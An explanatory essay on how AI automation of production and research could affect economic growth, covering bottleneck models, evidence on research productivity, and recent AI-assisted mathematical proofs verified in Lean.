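Automating the production of goods would probably do more for growth than automating research, which is where the last invention argument starts. This is the main finding of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), a review of the economic literature. The review separately considers what happens if machines can do all the work of producing goods and if they can do all the research.

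Today, a firm that keeps buying machines soon runs short of people to operate them, so growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. If machines could replace workers everywhere, including in the factories that build machines, the economy could expand its workforce by building more of them. Output would then grow exponentially even if technology did not improve, and faster than exponentially if the machines kept getting better.

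Natural resources would put some limit on growth. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to natural resources at less than 5%. In one version of their model, resources keep a 5% share after full automation and machines earn nearly all the rest. The long-run growth rate of output is then the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05. If technology kept improving at its old pace of 1.25% a year, output would eventually grow by 25% a year, compared with about 1.9% when capital's share is one third.

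That is slightly more than the 22% a year needed to fit a century of income growth into a decade, and it involves no speed-up in discovery. Faster science and greater wealth can therefore each happen without the other. However, the calculation assumes that producers can keep substituting machines for resources. If they can't, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which new technology lets people do more with the same resources. It also assumes robots that can do all physical work, including building more robots, whereas researchers might automate much of science with software.

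Automating research alone has a less certain effect. With returns to research effort of about one third, Trammell and Korinek find that it would not produce explosive growth. In their model, long-run technology growth would rise from one third to one half of the labour force's growth rate. If the labour force grew by 1% a year, technology growth would rise from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

By one estimate, if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The number of chips has been growing fast enough to double that workforce every ten months. Research effort could therefore rise enormously before diminishing returns slowed progress, and some of the extra research could go into automating production.

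Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why automated research might do better or worse than the historical ratio suggests. Large AI systems may coordinate more easily than crowds of human researchers. Returns have also been far higher than average in some fields, perhaps about 5 in semiconductors if the industry's progress did not depend on discoveries made elsewhere. But some research may have to happen in sequence, or may need information that only a growing economy produces.

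Incentives could hold research back too. A firm pays for innovation because it can profit from a better product until a rival improves on it. If AI brings the next improvement within weeks, the firm may earn too little to justify the investment. In one model, partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

Automating both research and production has the strongest effect, because each eases the limits on the other. If research is fully automated, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that growth becomes explosive once capital's share in production passes about 69%. That share is about one third today, so reaching 69% would require extensive automation outside the laboratory, though it would still leave people a good deal of work. This helps explain how Davidson and colleagues' simulation can produce explosive growth when automating research alone would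 not. Software, where returns to research appear to be highest, is also central to their simulation.

### Which inputs are measured

A growth model can show what follows from a set of assumptions and which of them matter most. It cannot show that they are true. The main inputs to these models differ a good deal in how well researchers know them:

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in human research effort | 4% a year | Measured: about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015 |
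| λ ÷ β for the whole economy | About one third | Estimated from the same period |
| λ by itself | 0.75 | Assumed, with some evidence that it is above 0.5 |
| Growth in AI research effort after it matches human effort | Fivefold a year in the conservative case | Extrapolated from trends in chips and algorithms |
| λ ÷ β for AI software | About 1 to 1.9 | Estimated from limited data |
| Rise in research effort per point of AI capability | About 9% | Rough calculation from a company's survey of its staff |
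| Share of AI companies' research spending that goes on running AI researchers | Unknown | Almost no public data |

The best-measured values describe past human research, but the results depend mostly on how AI researchers would perform at a scale nobody has seen. The first three rows alone show that a compressed century needs research effort to rise several hundredfold or more. That rise would have the expected effect only if λ stayed near 0.75 far outside the range where anyone has observed it.

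Better data would settle some of this uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to find out how well one can replace the other. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

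## Growth models in which bottlenecks hold progress back

The equations for automated research treat research effort as a single quantity, so a million virtual researchers raise it by the same amount whether or not they can run an experiment. Economists who study bottlenecks instead split research into tasks. AI may do some tasks very well and others not at all, so the outcome depends on how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little work on others.

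### Why every task becomes essential

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another. If firms respond by using 0.5% more of it relative to the other, σ is 0.5. A standard formula for combining two equally important tasks into output Y is:

Y = (½ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of the two tasks. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as the amount of that task grows. Output then depends almost entirely on the other task.

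If σ is 0.5 and both tasks start at 1, output is also 1. Increasing the first task tenfold raises output to 1.82, and increasing it a thousandfold raises output to 1.998, but no increase can raise it to 2. Output falls to zero if either task does, so economists call every task essential in this case. If σ is 2, a thousandfold increase in the first task raises output to about 266, and output would stay above zero even without the second task.

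Charles Jones, an economist who studies long-run growth, calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links". In a Stanford talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he applied the idea to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. Infinite free software would make the country only about 2% richer, because people would still need food, houses and haircuts.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti make this calculation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is 0.5 and the share is small, the gain is about equal to the share. When σ is 0.3, the main value in the paper's March 2026 version, making software infinitely productive would add only 0.9% to GDP.

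The elasticity matters much more when AI takes over a large part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti also consider a case in which infinitely productive AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. GDP would rise by about 19% if σ is 0.3, rise by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triple if σ is 0.75.

These gains are small partly because nothing else changes, so the people AI replaces produce nothing new. If all the freed labour could move to the remaining tasks and be just as useful there, the 19% gain would become about 78%. Accountants need time to become electricians, so the true gain would probably start near 19% and rise as people retrained.

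Spending on computers is good evidence that the elasticity is below one. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to about 3% in recent data. If more computing could easily have made up for the work computers can't do, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on computers as they became cheaper. This evidence is about past computers, though, which could do far fewer kinds of work than AI can.

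Weak links also make failures reduce output more than comparable improvements raise it. Making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, but making them a tenth as productive cuts it by 68% at first, according to figures from Jones and Tonetti's model that Neely (2026) quotes in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*. The formula gives the same results with σ at 0.2. Neely gives the example of a faulty router at one radio facility in Arkansas that grounded flights across the United States in November 2026. In a paper with the same title as the talk, Charles Jones warns that harm from AI could therefore arrive sooner than the large benefits.

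### How much of research would AI have to do?

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, applies the same reasoning to research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, takes up Amodei's question about the returns to intelligence and tries to turn it into something measurable. His answer depends on three quantities:

- γ (gamma), the share of research tasks that machines can do.
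- M, how productive the machines are at those tasks.
- θ (theta), the strength of the bottlenecks. It equals (σ−1)/σ, so θ is −1 when σ is 0.5. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the slowest task alone sets the pace.

He imagines a laboratory that has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines to make as much progress as possible. In his Proposition 1, progress per dollar is proportional to:

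1 ÷ [γ × (μ/M)^b + (1−γ) × (w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

Here μ is the cost of a machine, w is a researcher's wage and H is a researcher's productivity. The part in square brackets, raised to the power 1/b, is the average cost of getting research done. If AI becomes infinitely good at its tasks, M goes to infinity and the first term disappears. Compared with a laboratory where people do everything, progress per dollar is then multiplied by (1−γ)^((1−θ)/θ):

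| Share of tasks AI does infinitely well | Strictest bottlenecks | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

When AI does 90% of the tasks, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the remaining tenth, so it can hire ten times as many people for each of those tasks. Under the strictest bottlenecks, output rises only tenfold. With θ at −1, it rises a hundredfold, because output is then a harmonic mean across tasks, and the automated tasks no longer lower it.

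Machines already account for roughly a third of research spending in real laboratories. If those machines became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, progress would speed up only 2.25 times with θ at −1. If AI could replace only half of them, since it can't replace a telescope or a building, the speedup would be only 1.44 times.

Amodei expects AI to speed up biology tenfold. That would require AI to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do, even if it were infinitely good at them. A country of geniuses in a datacentre could therefore fall short if more than half of researchers' work had to happen outside the computer. If AI took over 80% of the tasks, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. Benjamin Jones concludes that widening what AI can do matters more than making it better at a narrow set of tasks.

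By this reasoning, the effects should differ greatly between fields, because thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software design but much less in drug development or particle physics. The economy depends on progress in many fields at once, so slow ones can hold back overall growth even if a few advance quickly. He calls this a "double bottleneck". The figures are also for the initial speed-up, which would fade if ideas became harder to find.

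The best evidence on θ comes from an earlier study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But they estimated it from differences between teammates, and bottlenecks between people and machines could be weaker or stronger.

Benjamin Jones also gives an informal argument from his own field, economics. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast. Strong bottlenecks would explain this gap, and so would the simpler possibility that computers could do only a small share of economists' tasks.

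Researchers could measure γ by breaking real projects into tasks and testing AI on each. PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, contains 8,316 tasks that examiners can mark separately. In 2025 the best system could do 21% of them. If θ is −1, even infinite AI skill at those tasks would make the work only 1.6 times as fast. The score is out of date, but the method would work equally well with newer systems.

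A speed-up well short of tenfold could still change people's lives. Benjamin Jones calculates that increasing productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would raise living standards about 50-fold in 150 years, compared with about 15-fold at the old rate.

### Research that has to wait

In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory can use the money it saves to speed up the tasks that AI can't do. Money can hire more technicians, but it can't make a two-year study of ageing mice finish in one. For work of this kind, Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that share a job, is a better guide. If a fraction p of the work can be split among N workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the speed-up is:

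1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of a job can be split among workers, a thousand workers finish the whole job 9.9 times as fast as one, and even a billion would be less than ten times as fast. In the table, AI that did 90% of the tasks infinitely well could bring a hundredfold speed-up, but only because the laboratory could put more people on the remaining tasks. If the remaining tenth of the work is waiting, more people can't shorten it, and the speed-up is limited to tenfold.

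AI research has the same problem. If a team takes two days to plan an experiment and five to train a small model, virtual researchers who planned instantly would make the cycle only 1.4 times as fast. They could also plan a hundred experiments at once, but running them would take more chips, and the virtual researchers need chips too.

How much this slows the feedback loop depends on σ, which measures how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose chips for experiments account for half the cost of AI research and their number stays fixed. If σ were 0.5, an unlimited supply of free virtual researchers would only double the rate of progress, but if σ were 1 or above, the rate would have no upper limit. The estimates that Chan and colleagues collected don't settle which range is more likely. More efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments, though it would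 help less if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

### What past automation implies

Charles Jones and Tonetti try to estimate how quickly machines remove weak links. They start with American private business from 1950 to 2023, using official data on output, labour and capital. The data don't record which tasks machines had taken over, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each sector they studied, 100 or more essential tasks that existed throughout the period and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates.

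By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over roughly 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

A firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so switching saves almost nothing at first. The benefit comes later, because machines improve much faster than people. In private business, the productivity of machines at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even if the existing machines had improved just as fast.

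These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how consistent the answers are, but ChatGPT could make the same error every time.

For the future, they build a model in which automation speeds up research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In one simulation, machines keep improving at their historical pace. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have done. The March 2026 version gave these results:

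- At the historical pace, economic growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant.
- At the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite just before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

If machines could never do the last few per cent of tasks, growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. In the slower simulation, however, this makes no visible difference for 75 years, so economists could not tell from growth figures during that time whether full automation was coming.

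Jones and Tonetti's numbers have changed since March, when they warned that this might happen. In Charles Jones's slides of 1 May 2026, growth in the fast simulation reaches 13% a year, while the slow simulation has hardly changed. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, Bayesian Investor dates the 13% growth to 2040 and gives the model's elasticity as 0.2, down from 0.3 in March. Jones and Tonetti published a new version on 23 November 2026 as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

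Charles Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in Huxiu's Chinese translation of his *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article. He had finished the article before the company approached him, and the March simulations also came earlier.

### How uncertain is the elasticity?

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) criticizes people who appeal to bottlenecks for often failing to say how much faster growth could still become. That criticism no longer applies to these two models, and the growth they allow can be very fast. But their results depend on numbers that economists don't know well.

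Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity, σ, on studies of how easily firms can replace workers with machines. One review of such studies found an average of 0.3, while some recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures are upper limits for σ because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, whereas σ measures only how well one task can replace another.

A rule in their paper allows a rough check of how much the choice matters. For the middle case, in which the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, the strength of the feedback between automation and research is approximately:

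(0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. The 0.5% is how much people improve at their tasks each year, and 3% is the economy's initial growth rate. Growth eventually explodes if the result is above 1:

| Automation rate | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
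| 4% (computer industry) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 strengthens the feedback by about half, and moving from the first automation rate to the second roughly doubles it. The slow simulation, with a more exact value of 0.95, is very close to the threshold, so a small error in either input could determine whether growth eventually explodes or settles at a steady rate. Even the steady rate would be about 19% a year, but the economy would approach it extremely slowly.

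### Could AI avoid the slow tasks?

AI might also help people redesign a process to remove the slow task rather than speed it up. For example, photographers once had to develop film, but digital cameras made that step unnecessary for most people.

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks but allows new ways of doing each one. Their example is tilling soil, which farmers first did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Whether the model can represent digital photography depends on how the tasks are defined. A digital camera is a better machine for the task "make a picture", but if the list includes "develop the film", that task remains essential for ever in the model. A list of narrowly defined tasks would therefore make bottlenecks look more permanent than they are.

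It is unclear how often AI could get around bottlenecks in research. A computer model that reliably predicted a drug's side effects would remove the need for many experiments, but researchers would first have to run experiments to check its predictions.

### How soon could machines do nearly everything?

Davidson and colleagues argue that automation can overcome bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's own equations can be used to estimate how quickly. In 2023 people still did 19% of the tasks. If that share fell to just under 5% in ten years, with the elasticity σ at 0.3, and machines became plentiful enough for workers' share of income to hold steady, income per person would rise a little over sevenfold. That is as much as in a century of growth at 2% a year. The elasticity makes little difference here, since with σ at 0.2 the share would have to fall to just under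 4% for the same rise in income.

To get there, machines would have to take over about 13% of people's remaining tasks every year. That is nearly eight times the historical rate for private business and about three times the rate in the computer industry. These tasks would also have to include a lot of physical work.

The two camps disagree about this assumption. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. Other bottlenecks would remain, such as energy, but human labour would no longer be the main one, and growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

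Bayesian Investor's main evidence is that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks on a computer. Bayesian Investor argues that skills now carry over from one task to another, so a trend based on older, single-purpose machines is a poor guide. This is a reasonable objection to a model whose data end between 2017 and 2023. But the 2030 date depends on this progress extending to physical work, which is mostly a prediction.

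Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the two groups disagree because economists see weak links as serious constraints. Many of those economists accept that AI will become extremely capable. Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

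Faster automation can also produce very fast growth in a model that Charles Jones helped to build. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Clark used in his lecture, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and economic growth reaches 15% a year. In this model, unlike in the calculation about infinite cognitive work, people displaced by AI can look for jobs in other occupations.

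Repeating Jones and Tonetti's exercise for the years since 2023 could narrow the disagreement well before 2040. A rate still near 2% would support their slower simulation, while one above 10% would support their critics. The result would be most informative for building, nursing and laboratory work, where AI needs more than a computer.

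## What the history of research and growth shows

Growth models depend heavily on how much faster technology improves when more people work on it. History offers a test, because the number of researchers has risen for most of a century. Yet incomes in rich countries aren't growing many times faster than in the 1930s, as they would be if progress had sped up in proportion. Economists disagree about why.

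### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep progress going. They divided research spending by the average wage of a skilled worker to get an "effective" number of researchers, which counts money spent on equipment as though it had hired people. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the researchers were trying to improve, such as crop yields, divided by that number.

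For the American economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has fallen by almost half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, halving every 13 years or so.

The best-known example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers kept up this pace for decades, but doing so eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

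Bloom and colleagues found much the same elsewhere. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept rising at a fairly steady pace while research on them expanded, so research productivity fell by around 5% a year. For cancer, they compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. The ratio fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial in 1985 to just over one in 2006. Research productivity also fell in most of the publicly traded companies they studied.

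The increase in chip researchers between 1971 and 2014 was spread over more than twenty doublings in the number of transistors per chip, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. In the economy as a whole, using MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, steady growth requires about nine times as many researchers after each doubling of technology. A million AI researchers might therefore achieve far more in chip design than in a typical industry.

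Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that adding researchers is the right remedy if a lack of research effort is holding growth back. But the effect of a single increase is temporary. If research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady, a tenfold increase is enough for only about 43 years.

How much AI could speed up science depends largely on why research has become less productive. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) describes one possible reason, a "burden of knowledge". Every discovery adds to what later researchers have to learn, so each of them masters a smaller share of it. He cites a study of papers and patents which found that researchers' work had less impact the further they moved from their previous subjects, and that this penalty was larger in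 the 2010s than in the 1970s.

This burden should limit an AI system much less if the system has read most of what scientists have written. But if researchers have used up the easy ideas, AI will face the same hard ones that people do. The figures from Bloom and colleagues can't separate these two causes.

### Is the shortage one of ideas?

Bloom and colleagues infer how many ideas researchers produce from how fast productivity grows. But growth could slow even if ideas were plentiful, for example if firms became slower to copy one another's best methods. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore use patents to count ideas directly, and separately measure how much growth accompanies them. Their data come from confidential census records of American private businesses from 1977 to 2021.

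They find that patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose about 1.5-fold from the late 1970s to the 2010s. Among publicly traded companies alone, the ratio fell, as earlier studies had found. But those companies' share of patents has shrunk, and manufacturers' share fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. Studies limited to either group therefore miss a growing share of American invention.

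Extra research spending also seems to yield more than it used to. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research went on to get about 2.5% more patents, compared with about 4.6% more in the 2010s. These are correlations, and a promising new market could raise both research and patents, but such effects could explain the trend only if they had grown over time.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. If a firm's stock of patents grew by an extra ten percentage points over five years, its sales per worker grew by an extra 1.2 points in the late 1970s and 3.7 points between 2012 and 2017. After the early 1990s, the growth that firms shared regardless of their patents declined. Between 2007 and 2012, for instance, the sales of patenting firms fell by about 6% in total, although their new patents alone predicted a rise of about 2%.

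Fort and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they suggest that ideas may be spreading less easily between firms. The Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, adds two possibilities. The workforce has been growing more slowly, which reduces the number of new firms, and large companies may use political connections to hold back competitors.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms keep some inventions secret and patent others that are trivial. Fort and colleagues partly deal with this by also counting how often other firms cite a patent and how many patents are breakthroughs, meaning they differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Both measures rose relative to research spending over the whole period, though breakthroughs surged in the 1990s and then dropped sharply.

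The two teams also mean different things by research productivity. Suppose 100 researchers always find 100 new ideas a year. When the world has 1,000 ideas, a year's work adds 10% to the stock, but when it has 10,000, the same work adds only 1%. Fort and colleagues count ideas per researcher, which doesn't change in this example. Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate by the number of researchers, and that figure falls tenfold.

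Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more research can produce more patents each year without making the stock of patents grow faster. They also report that the national stock has been growing faster, which doesn't look like ideas steadily running out. But research spending roughly tripled over the same period, so their results don't rule out that steady growth takes more and more research.

If the relationship between firms' research spending and patents in the 2010s held at any scale, a hundredfold increase in spending would produce about nine times as many patents a year (100^0.48), close to Amodei's tenfold speed-up. But the estimate comes from individual firms making ordinary changes to their budgets. If every firm increased its research spending a hundredfold at once, many would probably invent the same things.

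In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the returns to research rose sharply among American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They concluded that research was also going out of date faster as competition over technology increased. If every firm had AI researchers, some of the extra work might just replace what a competitor had invented a few months earlier.

Even nine times as many patents would not bring nine times as much growth if other problems were holding firms back. If ideas spread slowly because small firms lack people who understand them, AI could help by explaining and adapting the ideas. It would help less with a shortage of new firms or a law that protects an established company.

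### Two thousand centuries or two

Over a much longer period, progress did speed up as the population grew. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained this with a simple model. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from each one.

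Before modern times, better technology mostly increased the population rather than making each person richer. More people then produced more inventions, which supported still more people. In Kremer's model, the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so growth is explosive.

The data fit this fairly well until recently. In 1800 there were about 900 million people, and the population was growing by about 0.6% a year. By 1960 there were about 3 billion, growing by 2% a year, so both figures had more than tripled. Estimates for ancient times are rough and fit less well. Population was apparently growing more slowly in AD 1 than in 1000 BC, although there were more than three times as many people.

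Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had started with the most people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania. This supports the model, but there are only a few cases, and these places also differed in climate, crops and animals.

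Progress can accelerate in this way even if ideas get harder to find. In one version of the model, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so the same number of inventors produces ever slower growth. When the population doubles, its growth rate still rises by nearly 60%, because the number of inventors grows fast enough to make up for the difficulty.

The feedback weakened in the twentieth century, when people in richer countries started having fewer children, so higher output no longer led to a matching increase in inventors. AI could restore the link, because a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them. Kremer's work is therefore some of the best historical evidence for expecting a great acceleration, although it only covers growth of up to about 2% a year, well below rates such as 20%.

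In the United States, by contrast, income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, apart from disruptions such as the Great Depression, and is now 18 to 20 times what it was then. In that time Americans adopted electricity, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Many of these inventions also automated some of the work of researchers. Yet Charles Jones, in an article quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, observes that none of them seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

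In a talk in February 2026, Charles Jones suggested that inventions like electricity may be what kept growth from slowing down, and that AI could be the latest of them. In that case, AI might be as important as electricity, and growth would still be about 2% a year.

Computing power is an input that has grown much faster than economic output. Charles Jones estimates that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. At 2% growth a year, income per person rises less than threefold in 50 years. Someone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have predicted much faster economic growth. Jones attributes the gap to weak links, the slowly improving parts of production that limit total output.

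Much depends on which period seems typical. The post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* treats the slower growth of the past 50 years as an exception to a long history of acceleration. That is right by Kremer's measure, since even 2% growth would once have been extraordinary. But only the last 150 years include large research laboratories, so they are more relevant to what happens when firms hire more researchers.

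### How much growth came from deliberate research?

Even if AI made research much faster, economic growth might not rise as much, because a good deal of past growth had causes other than research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculation that research paid for by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Erdil and Barnett use another study to estimate that publicly funded research added about the same.

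Together these add up to 0.4 percentage points a year, which is half of the growth in total factor productivity but only about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in labour productivity. Roughly half of that 1.9% came from giving workers more machines and buildings. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

Taken literally, these figures mean that making research alone ten times faster would raise labour productivity growth from 1.9% to about 5.5% a year. That would be remarkable, but it is a quarter of the rate needed for a compressed century of income growth. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to bring very fast growth, but mainly by doing ordinary work across the economy.

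This calculation probably understates how much research adds to growth, because better technology also leads firms to invest in more machines. With capital's share of income at one third, 0.4 percentage points of technological progress eventually add about 0.6 points to growth, nearly a third of the total. On that basis, a tenfold speed-up would raise growth to about 7%.

Benjamin Jones argues more broadly that new technology drives growth. In 1850 it took five or six months to travel from Illinois to California by covered wagon, and now it takes less than five hours by jet. Adding more wagons could not have made the trip that fast. His point doesn't directly contradict the estimate, because new technology can also come from tinkering in workshops, which does not count as research spending.

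Erdil and Barnett accept that the official data may miss some of the benefits of research, so they repeat the comparison using Bloom and colleagues' assumption that research explains all growth in total factor productivity. On that assumption, a 1% increase in research spending raises output by about 0.3%, which is similar to the effect of 1% more capital and half the effect of 1% more labour.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses mostly on which jobs AI companies will automate first rather than on these numbers. It suggests they might start with AI research, because they know it well, pay its researchers very high salaries and face few regulations there. Research can also tolerate many bad ideas if a few are brilliant, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. In a comment on the post, a reader adds that a cure for cancer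 would be worth far more to people than its effect on GDP.

These are good reasons to expect early automation of AI research, but they apply less well to other sciences. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as preparing tissue samples and writing grant applications, and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone.

### Machines that helped with research

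Erdil and Barnett also argue that people have already automated large parts of research without any explosion of progress. Programmers share libraries of ready-made code, and laboratories use machines for work that technicians once did by hand. By early 2025 many researchers had AI tools to help them write programs, though those tools were much less capable than today's.

All these inventions still left some of the work to people. An electron microscope can show the structure of a cell, but a biologist has to decide which cell to look at and what the picture means. As long as tasks like these limit the pace of research, growth can stay steady. The past 150 years are therefore consistent both with the view that AI will make little difference to growth and with the view that growth will rise sharply once automation is nearly complete.

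Historical data are most useful for predicting the effects of AI while people still do essential parts of research, and they give little reason to expect a tenfold speed-up across the economy during that period. They are much less useful for predicting what would follow, because no earlier invention could choose a question, investigate it and build on the answer, and no society has been able to copy its best researchers.

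## Discoveries AI systems have made so far

AI systems can now investigate some questions and build on the answers, although people usually still choose the questions. They have made the most progress in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where nobody has to wait for an experiment. In biology, chemistry and materials science, they suggest new molecules and materials much faster than laboratories can test them.

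### Mathematics and computer science

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer, though irregularly, as numbers get larger. It implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a standard formula by much more than the square root of x. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, according to *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026).

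On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In his letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he identified a part of number theory where they might work again. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him, with dozens of steps that amazed him. The letter's timeline covers about six weeks, from a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the finished argument on 16 November. Just before the release, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035.

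The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers confirmed within a day that the proof was correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis exactly as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent programs then checked the logic, one of them in less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

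OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 372 groups of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns long lists of rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Its claim is that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the rules, finding one that satisfies at least 1% can be extremely hard. It follows that for many practical problems, such as dividing a network in two, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard ones (unless P = NP, which few experts believe).

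People seem to have done little of the mathematics in that release. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company began training the model only on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the paper on the conjecture is dated 23 September.

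A Lean proof confirms the Unique Games result, but apparently nobody understood it at first. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that she could read it only with help from an AI system, and she called its central construction "alien craziness".

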